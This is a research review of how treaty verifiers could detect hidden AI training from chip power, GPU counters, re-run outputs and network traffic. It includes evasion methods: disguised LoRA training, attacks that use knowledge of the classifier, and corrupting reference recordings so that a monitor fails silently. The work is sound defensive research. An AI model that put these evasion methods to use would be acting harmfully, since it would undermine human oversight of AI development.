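Rahman and Tajdari tested how well the forest transferred between chips by fitting it on eight GPU models and testing it on the ninth, holding out each model in turn. It scored 100 per cent on every model except the B200, where it scored either 99.4 or 99.8 per cent (the paper gives both figures). Forests fitted on a single chip transferred less reliably. Those fitted on one data-centre chip and tested on another stayed above 90 per cent, but those fitted on a consumer chip often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips.

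The near-perfect scores are easier to achieve than they may seem. Many of the same workloads ran on several chips, so a forest tested on a new chip had usually trained on the same workloads on other chips. Several chips also closely resembled another in the collection, such as the two versions of the A100. The B200 is perhaps the best stand-in for future hardware, because it was the only data-centre chip of its generation. When Rahman and Tajdari held out an undisguised workload instead of a chip, average accuracy was 97.6 per cent. The forests therefore seem to handle unfamiliar chips better than unfamiliar workloads, at least among NVIDIA chips released since 2020.

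### Five rounds of concealment

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own detector. In each round they designed new disguises to fool the current classifier, added recordings of them to the training data, and retrained the classifier. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

The original classifier, fitted only on undisguised work, missed one family completely. When refitted with examples of a family, it caught all of that family. The better test was to leave out each family in turn and fit the classifier on the others. Detection of the omitted family averaged 95.2 per cent across the 18 families from the first four rounds, but was only 59 per cent for the worst family.

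In the fifth round, the evader could inspect the fourth round's classifier. Some of the resulting disguises got past that classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari then refitted it, again leaving the family under test out of the data. The refitted classifier caught 87 per cent of one family from this round and 43 per cent of the other, which used LoRA.

Even these figures may overstate how well the detector works. The evader had studied the fourth-round classifier, but the 43 and 87 per cent came from its successor, and nobody designed new disguises against that one. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they would need more rounds to know whether resistance improves or an evader with inside knowledge can always escape detection.

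They call the fifth round a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. Under a treaty, this could be normal, because a government is unlikely to accept monitoring equipment in its data centres without learning how it works. Kimpson and colleagues assume an operator who knows both the detector and its threshold.

Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were much easier to detect. The detector caught at least 99.6 per cent of each such family, even when it had not been trained on that family. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the distinctive traffic between GPUs in large-model training. However, none of their nine counters measures the direct links between GPUs, so the detector can only have picked up indirect effects of that traffic, such as changes in power. The result is encouraging for larger clusters, but it comes from four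 families of disguise on single servers.

They also give a physical reason to expect the detector to succeed eventually. Training on a text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it once, and so about three times as much energy. An operator can spread that energy use over time but cannot avoid it. However, the verifier does not know how much text the chip has processed, and a chip that trains on a little text can use the same energy as one that runs inference on a lot. A given energy budget therefore limits how much training an operator can hide, but it does not guarantee that the verifier will notice any.

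On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari found that it helped to compare the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. Some disguises put a heavy load on the computer's main processor, which the plug recorded but the GPU counters did not. In those runs, the machine drew 180 to 230 watts on top of the GPU's own power, compared with 68 to 80 watts in ordinary AI and scientific work.

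All of these results depend on genuine counter readings. An operator who controls the software could replace the readings with a recording of permitted work, and no classifier could correct for that. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that a real system would need tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protection for the monitoring program.

### A current probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe clamped around the power cable of a single H200 instead of the counters. The probe took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The 930 ordinary recordings consisted of 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work, so a detector that labelled every recording "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Their detector was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not used to fit it.

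The comparison was well controlled because nearly every recording used the same model, batch size and text length for training as for inference. The forest therefore could not distinguish the two by job size alone. The weight update stands out in the trace because it is limited by memory speed, which makes the current lower and smoother than in the forward and backward passes.

The result did not depend on the very fast sampling. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still 95 per cent. Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, so a cheaper recorder might be enough.

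Two choices limit what the 97 per cent figure covers. The researchers made sure that every recording of training contained at least one complete weight update, and reduced the batch size for some models to make it fit. A run with slower updates would need longer recordings. They also recorded only inference that resembled prefill, not decode, which left out most of what a chatbot's servers do.

They added 680 recordings of disguised training, 170 for each of four disguises. A forest fitted only on ordinary recordings detected one disguise every time, but it detected the hardest, a diluted form of LoRA, only 30 to 74 per cent of the time (ranges are 95 per cent intervals across the 17 models). Adding the other three disguises to the forest's training data raised this to between 48 and 88 per cent. Each of the other three, when held out in the same way, was detected at least 99 per cent of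 the time.

When the forest had trained on all four disguises but not on the model under test, it caught the hardest disguise 86 to 100 per cent of the time. An unfamiliar disguise therefore lowered the detection rate more than an unfamiliar model did. This is a problem for a verifier, who can collect many models during a halt but not disguises that an operator has kept secret.

Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that checks for the brief drop in current during a weight update, because the forest computes its features over the whole five seconds and, in the hardest disguise, the update fills only about 1 per cent of that time. The rule raised detection to between 98 and 100 per cent.

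That figure measures something different from the 48 to 88 per cent. The forest in the earlier test had no examples of the hardest disguise to learn from, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule specifically to catch it, so the figure shows that they could repair a known weakness. The rule caused no new false alarms on the ordinary recordings because they set its threshold to ensure that. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, there were some false alarms.

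They also measured how much each disguise slowed training and published the results for four models. The three disguises that trained all the weights cut training speed by between 28 and 56 per cent. If training on a large cluster slowed by the same proportion, a run that should take 28 hours would take 39 to 64. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such slowdowns make hiding uneconomic at frontier scale. That may be true of a company renting its chips, but a government that wanted a banned model could surely wait another day or two. The detector caught these three disguises almost every time, which is a better reason for optimism.

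The hardest cases in the two studies cannot show whether the fast probe beats the slow counters, as Gargiulo and Kulp cautiously suggest, because the disguises were different. Rahman and Tajdari's evader had access to the classifier, while Gargiulo and Kulp used fixed disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp also quote 98.2 per cent as the other study's average on unseen disguises, but that is its overall accuracy. The average was 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent with the fifth round included. A fair comparison would require recording the same disguised runs with both instruments at once.

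### The same recipe on another group's recordings

Neither study tested its detector on workloads written by somebody else. Kimpson did this for the current probe, as a side experiment in his work on declared workloads. He downloaded all 1,610 recordings, downsampled them to match his own equipment, and refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers, one on the ordinary recordings alone and one with the disguised recordings added. He then ran both on his own recordings from the same type of GPU and probe.

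| Kimpson's recordings | Windows flagged, fitted without disguises | Windows flagged, fitted with disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Generating text (decode) | 0% | 0% |
| Reading prompts (prefill) | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training hidden beside inference, hardest run | 0% | 100% |
| Training hidden beside inference, two other runs | 100% | 100% |

Both classifiers transferred perfectly to undisguised training. But one missed a hidden run completely, and the other caught it but also flagged all prefill, which is ordinary permitted work. Kimpson points out that a verifier could not have predicted from the original data which failure to expect.

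The failure on prefill is surprising because all of Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings resembled prefill. Both classifiers handled decode without error, even though none of the recordings were of decode. A verifier who judged by the names of the workloads would have expected errors on decode rather than prefill.

An average over all inference can hide this failure. Kimpson counted the comparison as valid only if each classifier flagged at least 80 per cent of undisguised training and at most 20 per cent of declared inference. The classifier whose training examples included disguised workloads passed, flagging 16.7 per cent of inference, but only because he had recorded five times as much decode as prefill. On a server that did only prefill, the same classifier would have raised false alarms constantly.

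Several limitations make the exact numbers less reliable. Kimpson did not have the original classifiers, and his refitted version reached only 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the 97 per cent that Gargiulo and Kulp report. He used 25 features instead of 30, and his recorder lacked a filter that affects the higher frequencies. His model was also far smaller than any of theirs. The prefill came from a single run and the missed training from another, so the check shows that these failures can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

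The equipment is probably not the whole explanation. Kimpson also made 300 new recordings on his own GPU and probe, following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, and fitted a third classifier to them. It did well in cross-validation on these recordings, but on his main recordings it flagged all of the prefill and only 0.6 per cent of the hardest hidden run. Since the chip and probe were the same, the most likely cause is differences in the workloads or between recording sessions.

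Accuracy measured within one laboratory is therefore good evidence that the signal exists, but weak evidence of the error rate elsewhere. The developers choose the models, batch sizes, software and disguises, and cross-validation keeps those choices the same in the data used to fit the detector and the data used to test it. Rahman and Tajdari ran tests across nine chips but supplied all the workloads themselves, so their results have the same limitation. A verifier should treat such scores as a best case until another group has tested the detector on its own workloads.

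A verifier can reduce false alarms by recording permitted work at the site and adding it to the detector's training data. Kimpson fitted a classifier to his own recordings, which included prefill but no training hidden beside inference. It flagged 4 per cent of prefill and still caught all the hidden training. Missed training is harder to correct than false alarms, because someone first has to hide a run that the detector misses and then reveal it.

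### Shared equipment and open recordings

Kimpson could make this comparison because both groups used the same facility and published their data. The facility, Amodo's Side Channel Cloud, hosts H200 GPUs fitted with current probes for outside researchers. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded short bursts there, while Kimpson recorded continuously to test alarms over hours of work.

A shared facility makes results easier to compare, but it can also give every study the same limitations. Both groups measured one type of GPU, with the probe on its auxiliary power cable. Kimpson notes that a probe there misses the current the GPU draws through its slot in the computer. A second facility with different chips and a different measurement method would help show which findings depend on the set-up.

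Gargiulo and Kulp released all their recordings, and Kimpson released his along with his analysis code. Rahman and Tajdari published the source code of their workloads and invited others to defeat their classifier. Anyone can now test a new detector against old disguises without owning a GPU. An operator can also test a new disguise, and Rahman and Tajdari's fifth round suggests how much that could help the operator. A verifier would be wise to use the open recordings for development and keep a separate set of disguises secret for the final test. Developers would learn something about the secret set from each score they received, so the verifier would need to replace it regularly.

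A more ambitious proposal is an open measurement observatory, in which publicly funded computing centres would publish labelled readings from their real AI work. It relies on public projects that build open models because they have large clusters and will share their data. AI companies will probably not share labelled data, and individual researchers, who will, have no large clusters. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss machine with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips that trained the open model Apertus. The observatory would start with the chips' own counters, which are already in place, and could add network taps and power probes later.

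Such an archive would include long runs, breakdowns and many jobs sharing a machine, all of which the small trials lack. It would be most useful for measuring false alarms. It would be less useful for detecting cheating, because the centres that volunteered would be those with nothing to hide. An operator could also present its participation as a substitute for real inspection. The training ceiling would apply to public centres too, so they would have to record any runs above it before the halt began.

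## Methods that can be tested on permitted work

A detector that learns from examples of training can miss kinds of training that those examples don't cover. A verifier can avoid this problem by having the operator declare which models a cluster will serve, then checking that the cluster does only that work. Any undeclared work counts as an anomaly, whether it is training or a weather simulation.

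This makes testing much easier during a halt. Inference stays legal, so the verifier can run such a check for years on real services in the world's largest clusters. The verifier needs examples of training only as positive controls.

The verifier cannot assume that a rival's cluster is running only permitted work, so an alarm there during the trial period could be a false alarm or a real violation. The most reliable false-alarm rates will come from services that the verifier can inspect fully, which in practice means those in its own country. Each government could measure these rates at home and exchange the results.

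### The signature check

Scher and Thiergart suggested using a period of temporary access to the operator's own chips to make the recordings for a signature check. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that based such a check on signals measured outside the chip, so he ran one with his current probe.

His declared work was serving one model with 168 million weights. It came in three kinds: decode, prefill and idle, when the chip waits for requests. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each to 25 features, which describe the shape of the current but not its level. He then fitted an *isolation forest*. Each of its 500 trees splits the windows repeatedly, every time at a random value of a random feature. A window unlike the others ends up alone after a few splits, while a typical one takes many. The score of a window x is

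s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c)

where h(x) is the average number of splits it takes to isolate x, and c is the number one would expect in a random tree of the same size, about 10 with Kimpson's settings. A window that takes the expected number scores 0.5, and a score closer to 1 means a stranger window. The forest never sees any training.

To turn scores into alarms, Kimpson took separate recordings of decode and idle and set the threshold at the score that 5 per cent of their windows exceeded. The threshold was 0.629, or about seven splits.

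The check flagged every window of training that ran beside inference on the same chip, and at least 99.9 per cent of windows under each of the other four disguises. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and the one alarm came during that time. The remaining half-hour of text generation is too short to rule out several false alarms an hour. More data would be easy to collect during a halt, since one inference server running for a month would supply about 1,500 times as much text generation as Kimpson's test day.

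The check is designed to flag everything undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while a classifier fitted to examples of training raised no alarm. (The check also flags training that discards its results.) An operator would therefore have to declare its maintenance jobs and benchmarks as well as every model it serves, and the verifier would need new recordings before each addition.

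A long declaration could weaken the check. Even with one small model, declared work scored from 0.39 to 0.68, while training and undeclared non-AI work scored from 0.66 to 0.71. The hidden run that most resembled inference never scored below 0.658. Kimpson estimated that the threshold might reach 0.641 with different calibration recordings, leaving a margin of only 0.017. A real service handles many models under changing load, so the range of normal scores will probably widen. Kimpson did not test how much of the margin would remain.

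### When the reference recording is wrong

The recordings of declared work are the check's *reference*. One part of the reference defines normal work, and a separate part sets the threshold. Kimpson changed each part to see the effect.

| Work that defines "normal" | Work that sets the threshold | Threshold | Hidden episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | All 188 caught | One in 8.8 hours |
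| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | On for 99.97% of idle |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | All 188 missed | None |

In the middle row, the verifier has forgotten that an idle chip is also permitted. The monitor is obviously useless, because it raises the alarm almost constantly while the chip idles. Kimpson calls this a loud failure.

The monitor in the bottom row fails silently. The forest still scores idle windows as abnormal, because the recordings that define normal work contain none. But the threshold is set so that 95 per cent of a separate set of recordings pass, and half of those are now idle. This raises the threshold enough to let idle windows through, and training windows then pass too. On declared work, this monitor looks slightly better than the working one. Only a positive control exposes the failure. On plain training, the working monitor flagged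 100 per cent of windows and the failed one flagged 0.17 per cent.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier makes the recordings that set the threshold. If training makes up slightly more than 5 per cent of those recordings, the 5 per cent rule can no longer exclude all of it, and the threshold rises into the range of the training scores. Adding 18 windows in this way could make Kimpson's check miss training that runs beside inference. Plain training scored even higher and stayed above the threshold, so it could not serve as the control.

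Corrupting the recordings that define normal work has more uneven effects. When training made up 7 per cent of these recordings, the monitor missed all full fine-tuning but still caught all LoRA training. It continued to detect part of the run that most resembled inference until training reached 60 per cent of the recordings.

A positive control therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the training the verifier is worried about would. Several controls are needed, and a sensible set would mix training with declared inference in different proportions, down to the smallest share of training that would still matter for the ceiling. The people watching the monitor should not know when the controls will run.

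The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow such short bursts even on large clusters. Five minutes of training on 10,000 H100s would need no approval, and that is ample time for a monitor that reacts in seconds. However, the operator would have to help run the controls, because it is in charge of the software, and would learn what the controls look like. The verifier could instead run them on its own identical chips, but would then have to assume that the operator's chips behave the same way.

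Kimpson compares the reference to a *template* in nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors measure one warhead that both sides accept as genuine and compare later items with that measurement. The hard part is showing that the first item is a real warhead (he cites a 2015 review by Yan and Glaser). If the host supplied a dummy, every later dummy would match it. An operator who trains while the reference is being recorded corrupts it in the same way, because later training will match it.

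Kimpson's remedy is for the verifier to witness the recording under conditions that prevent the operator from training a model. He also considers screening the recordings with a classifier built elsewhere, but its errors on prefill make that unreliable. Unlike a warhead inspector, an AI verifier can choose the prompts for the recording session and check the answers afterwards. Correct answers prove that the chip did the declared inference, but not that it did nothing else.

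Observing permitted services over a long period can establish most of what a verifier needs to know about the signature check: its false-alarm rate, how fast signatures drift, how often new software forces a new recording, and whether one reference can cover a hundred models. It can also reveal failures that produce visible signs, but it cannot reveal silent failures or measure the detection rate.

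### Re-running a sample of declared inference

A more direct check uses the cluster's outputs rather than its electrical signal. If the cluster serves the model its operator claims, anyone with the same model and prompts should be able to reproduce those outputs.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a complete system of this kind. It is meant to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre inside ordinary-looking answers, but the same steps would work for verifying a treaty. A gateway logs every prompt and answer, along with the model version and the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made while generating text. The verifier secretly picks a random sample from the log. A separate server then reruns the sampled prompts on a trusted copy of the model and compares the results with the logged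 answers.

The second run is faster than the first because the server already has the whole answer. It can compute the model's prediction at every position in a single pass over the prompt and answer, as in prefill. Rinberg and colleagues put the speedup at three to ten times.

However, the server needs the weights, and a government will not give its best model to a rival. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose doing the re-running in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

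### Why the answers differ

Two honest runs of the same model often give different results. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A GPU adds up thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is handling together. The difference is usually too small to matter, but occasionally it changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely word, and produced 80 different answers.

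This gives a cheating operator an excuse for every mismatch. The verifier can either tolerate small differences and measure them, or remove them.

Karvonen and colleagues tolerate them. At each position the model gives every possible next token i a score ℓ_i. The seed supplies a random number g_i for each token, and the software picks the token with the largest

z_i = ℓ_i + T g_i

where T, the *temperature*, sets how much randomness enters. A verifier who knows the seed can compute the same z values. If the operator's token has the largest z, the gap is zero. Otherwise the gap is the verifier's largest z minus the z of the operator's token. Honest rounding errors produce small, rare gaps, and more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens, with a limit on extreme values, and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

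Each test changed one setting of the declared inference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, the results depended heavily on how many tokens the verifier had. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and a score of 1 is perfect. The scores cover only thresholds that flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches.

| Change to the declared inference | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
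|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.79 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored conversation data compressed to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ten thousand tokens is a few dozen long answers, so on a busy service the verifier would detect most of these changes within seconds. The test in the last row failed because the honest runs that set the tolerance included two types of GPU, and the normal differences between them were larger than the effect of the higher temperature. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough. A different serving program caused such large differences in honest use that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. An operator who persuades the verifier to accept many kinds of hardware can therefore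 hide larger changes within the wider tolerance.

A tolerance leaves some room for false answers, and Rinberg and colleagues tried to measure how much. On a 30-billion-parameter model, their detector left less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers open to manipulation. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in one place and as 0.01 per cent in another. On a service with millions of answers a day, this hundredfold difference would determine whether anyone could follow up the alarms.

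The figure also assumes that nobody can alter the log, that the operator cannot predict the sample, and that no information leaves by any other route. A company defending itself against a thief can ensure much of this. Under a treaty, the suspect owns the building, so the verifier would have to enforce all three conditions with seals, guards and its own equipment.

### Removing the differences

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the tolerance is unnecessary. He ran the same inference repeatedly with ordinary serving software and got results identical to the last bit, as long as he kept five things fixed: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the model was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests changes while a service runs, and recording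 it takes one extra integer per step.

The exception was software that lets parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in certain routines for compressed models, and it prevented only one of the models he tested, Kimi-K2-Thinking, from being made reproducible. *LLM-42* (2026) describes another solution for services that cannot easily record their batch sizes. The software generates text normally, checks it against a reproducible calculation and rolls back any tokens that differ.

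The verifier doesn't need the operator's type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. For a model with 4 billion weights, it matched every intermediate value in the GPU calculations he compared it with. It doesn't cover some proprietary NVIDIA routines for short texts.

An exact match turns a statistical judgement into pass or fail. If a share p of the operator's records is false and the verifier re-runs k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

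P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.1 per cent and k at 3,200, the formula gives 96 per cent. This result doesn't depend on the size of the service, so the number of conversations to re-run stays the same as the service grows. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 conversations a day on a model with 100 billion active weights would keep about three server processors busy, or at least ten times as many if they also had to imitate a GPU's rounding.

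A halt hardly limits testing of this method. Operators can re-run millions of genuine answers and count the mismatches. Positive controls are also legal, because they require only false answers, which any finished model can produce. Karvonen and colleagues did no training in their tests. A verifier could have an operator secretly replace the declared model with another for an hour on a full-size cluster, then check whether the method detects the change.

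### The chip time that answers don't explain

These comparisons show that the answers are genuine, but they cannot detect training, which produces no answers. An operator who serves the declared model honestly on 90 per cent of its capacity and trains on the rest will pass every comparison. On a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the remaining tenth reaches the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

Re-running helps with this problem indirectly, because it also shows how much work the declared inference requires. The verifier can then add up the chip-hours that the declared work explains and check whether the remainder is enough for a banned run, which Scher and Thiergart call *compute accounting*. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay for people working on verification, sets the threshold at explaining more than 95 per cent of computation. Its reasoning is that a state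 might hide about 5 per cent of its chips in secret data centres anyway, so explaining more of the computation in declared data centres would gain little. That threshold looks too lenient for enforcing a fixed compute ceiling, since 5 per cent of a large cluster can reach the ceiling within weeks.

Energy use provides a second way to account for computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham estimate how many hidden operations could run on the electricity that the declared work doesn't explain. If hidden work could run at the lowest energy they measured for 8-bit arithmetic, 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, each unexplained joule could power about two trillion operations. Working components of a language model use at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so a joule could power at most about a fifth as many.

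At a site drawing 10 megawatts with 5 per cent of its energy unexplained, hidden work would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days at the lower energy per operation and 59 days at the higher. The 59-day figure holds only if hidden work must resemble the measured work. Kimpson reports that the bound tightens sharply once the verifier can re-run the declared work, presumably because this leaves less energy unexplained.

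The essay also proposes checking what the chips hold in memory. Every few minutes, the verifier would make the chips fill their memory with data computed from a given seed and ask for random pieces of it. A chip that had kept something else in that space could not produce the missing pieces in time. Afterwards the operator would reload the declared model. But an undeclared model of 1 gigabyte would take up only 0.005 per cent of the memory in a rack of 100 large GPUs. The test would therefore have to cover nearly all of the memory, which is probably impractical, according to the essay.

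Permitted work can also test these accounts at full scale. An undeclared but legal job uses chip time, energy and memory, so the verifier can hide one on a busy cluster and check whether it shows up in the accounts. Training is needed only to find out whether it can use capacity that inference leaves idle more efficiently than this substitute job does. Decode, for example, leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Small experiments on a few chips can make this comparison.

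### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

A verifier can also make large-scale training impractical instead of trying to identify the workload. Limiting the traffic between groups of chips slows the exchange of gradients but should not affect inference, because copies of a model that serve different users do not need to exchange data.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients takes up

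671 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes

A group of chips has to send and receive this much in each training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second, which they round to 10¹¹. For inference they take a group of 72 GPUs, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second

They round this to 10⁶. On these figures training needs 100,000 times as much traffic as inference.

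The experiment used four A100s in two servers joined by an ordinary network cable. Inference traffic between the servers averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Training traffic averaged about 1 gigabyte a second in one run and 2 to 3 in others. The ratio of training to inference traffic was again 100,000 or more, but it agrees with the estimate partly by luck, because both figures were low. The trained models were far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, which lowers the training figure, and the servers were lightly loaded, which lowers the inference figure. In the comparison of text, images and video, for example, a text request arrived only once every two seconds.

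Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Image generation at that same slow rate peaked at 700 kilobytes a second, so a busy group of 72 GPUs serving images would need a higher limit. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 at full speed would exceed the proposed limit with text alone.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a much lower estimate of what inference needs. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month on the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s. At 100 H100s to a rack, each rack handles about 6,000 tokens a second, or about 20 kilobytes, and the essay suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes a second. The two estimates differ by a factor of 70, mainly because one assumes chips at full speed and the other averages over a whole company. A month of measurements at real services would settle the matter, and these could be made during a halt.

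The same measurements would show how often services load new models, which exceeds any such limit. At 1 megabyte a second, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, stored at one byte per weight, would take nearly eight days to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts of faster transfer, or having a server that the verifier trusts inspect the weights before passing them on.

### Training that communicates rarely

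In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test of DiLoCo, with 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The cable carried no traffic for long periods, then bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes a second. These bursts were still at least 150 times the proposed limit and set off the alarm.

An enforced bandwidth limit is more effective than an alarm because it makes each burst of traffic take longer. At 1 megabyte a second, a full exchange for a model like DeepSeek-R1 would take more than 15 days. The 500 training steps between exchanges take only 83 minutes at 10 seconds each, so the run would proceed at less than 1/200 of its normal speed.

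Better algorithms could eliminate this large margin. The essay estimates that developers can already exchange data at least 1,000 times less often and can separately compress the data by a factor of 100, each with little loss. If these reductions multiplied, they would cancel the entire factor of 100,000, but the essay cites no frontier-scale run that combined them. It also argues that reinforcement learning might hardly slow down under current prototypes because it consists mostly of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both reinforcement learning and LoRA to future work.

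A more immediate problem is that the limit applies only to traffic leaving a group, so it doesn't restrict training inside one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips. If these are H100s training at full speed, they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without sending any gradients outside the group. A traffic limit can therefore enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP only if the groups are much smaller, or if something else checks what happens within them.

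Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because its monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines. The software reads the traffic counters only every 15 seconds and does not cover every connection. They did not test a model spread over dozens of GPUs, the kind the largest services use, and they made only one simple attempt to get around the limit.

Most of these weaknesses concern the limiter, which can be tested without any training. Random data loads a cable as well as gradients do, so engineers can send it through every port of a full-size cluster and measure how much gets out. Running real services behind the limiter can show how low the limit can go before users notice. During a halt, small training runs over an artificially slowed connection can give a first answer to how much a model can learn under the limit, but only for small models and known training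 methods.

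## Extending results from a few chips to a whole data centre

Most of the experiments so far used one to eight chips, but a verifier would have to watch clusters of 10,000 or more. Some of what changes at that scale can be worked out with simple arithmetic about how the chips' power draws add up. Engineers who build large clusters have also published measurements, mainly because they worry about the electricity grid.

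### How the rhythm grows

In a synchronised training run, every chip waits for the others before it starts the next step, so their dips in power coincide. If each of N chips swings by a watts, the cluster swings by N × a. Chips doing unrelated work rise and fall at different moments and partly cancel out. If each fluctuates by s watts, the total fluctuates by only about √N × s. The rhythm of training therefore exceeds the background by a factor of

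(a / s) × √N

The table takes 200 watts for both a and s, purely as an illustration.

| Chips | Swing if synchronised | Fluctuation if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 kW | 0.57 kW | 2.8 |
| 64 | 12.8 kW | 1.6 kW | 8 |
| 512 | 102 kW | 4.5 kW | 23 |
| 4,096 | 819 kW | 12.8 kW | 64 |

(A model that runs across eight chips makes those eight fluctuate together, so the real background from inference would be somewhat larger.)

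Published measurements support the synchronised column. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that power followed a square wave while eight servers trained a 70-billion-weight model, with regular drops on all of them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and other engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, gives readings from racks in a large production job. They say the swings grow in proportion to the number of GPUs and can reach tens of megawatts in one data centre. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates a swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, assuming that every chip drops from full power to idle.

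This rhythm is hardest to detect on a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed the power draw of one A100 by only about 0.4 per cent.

The sources disagree about how far power dips in a large run. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, use an average drop of 30 per cent, while *EasyRider* (2026) says large clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second. Part of the gap is probably due to differences in training software, since good software exchanges gradients while computation continues, which makes the dip shallower. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the exchange as a brief spike instead. A detector that looks for regular repetition could work in all these cases, unlike one that expects a dip of a certain depth.

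### What blurs or shifts it

Thousands of chips never keep perfect time. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. They found that power peaks there differ by milliseconds between chips and racks, even during synchronous pretraining. If these offsets follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the part of the signal that repeats f times a second keeps a fraction

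exp(−2π²f²σ²)

of its full strength. For σ = 5 milliseconds, a rhythm of one cycle a second keeps 99.95 per cent of its strength. A pattern that repeats 100 times a second keeps less than 1 per cent.

One slow chip, by contrast, slows the whole run because all the others wait for it. This lowers the signal's frequency without weakening it. When Ardestani and colleagues changed the power limit of one machine in a training job, the power draw of the rest of the job changed too. Kimpson and colleagues cite production studies in which faults and congestion slowed runs for tens of seconds to hours. A detector that searches for one fixed frequency would lose the signal during such a run.

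The dips can also be much more than a second apart. Choukse and colleagues say the interval depends on the size of the job and can be tens of seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* uses a range of one to ten seconds. A detector tuned on eight chips could therefore search the wrong range of intervals on 80,000 chips.

Other jobs on the same meter add their own patterns to its readings. Independent inference jobs mostly average out, but a few medium-sized training runs, each with its own rhythm, do not. The verifier then has to work out whether the strongest of several overlapping rhythms comes from a banned run.

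### Which other signals survive

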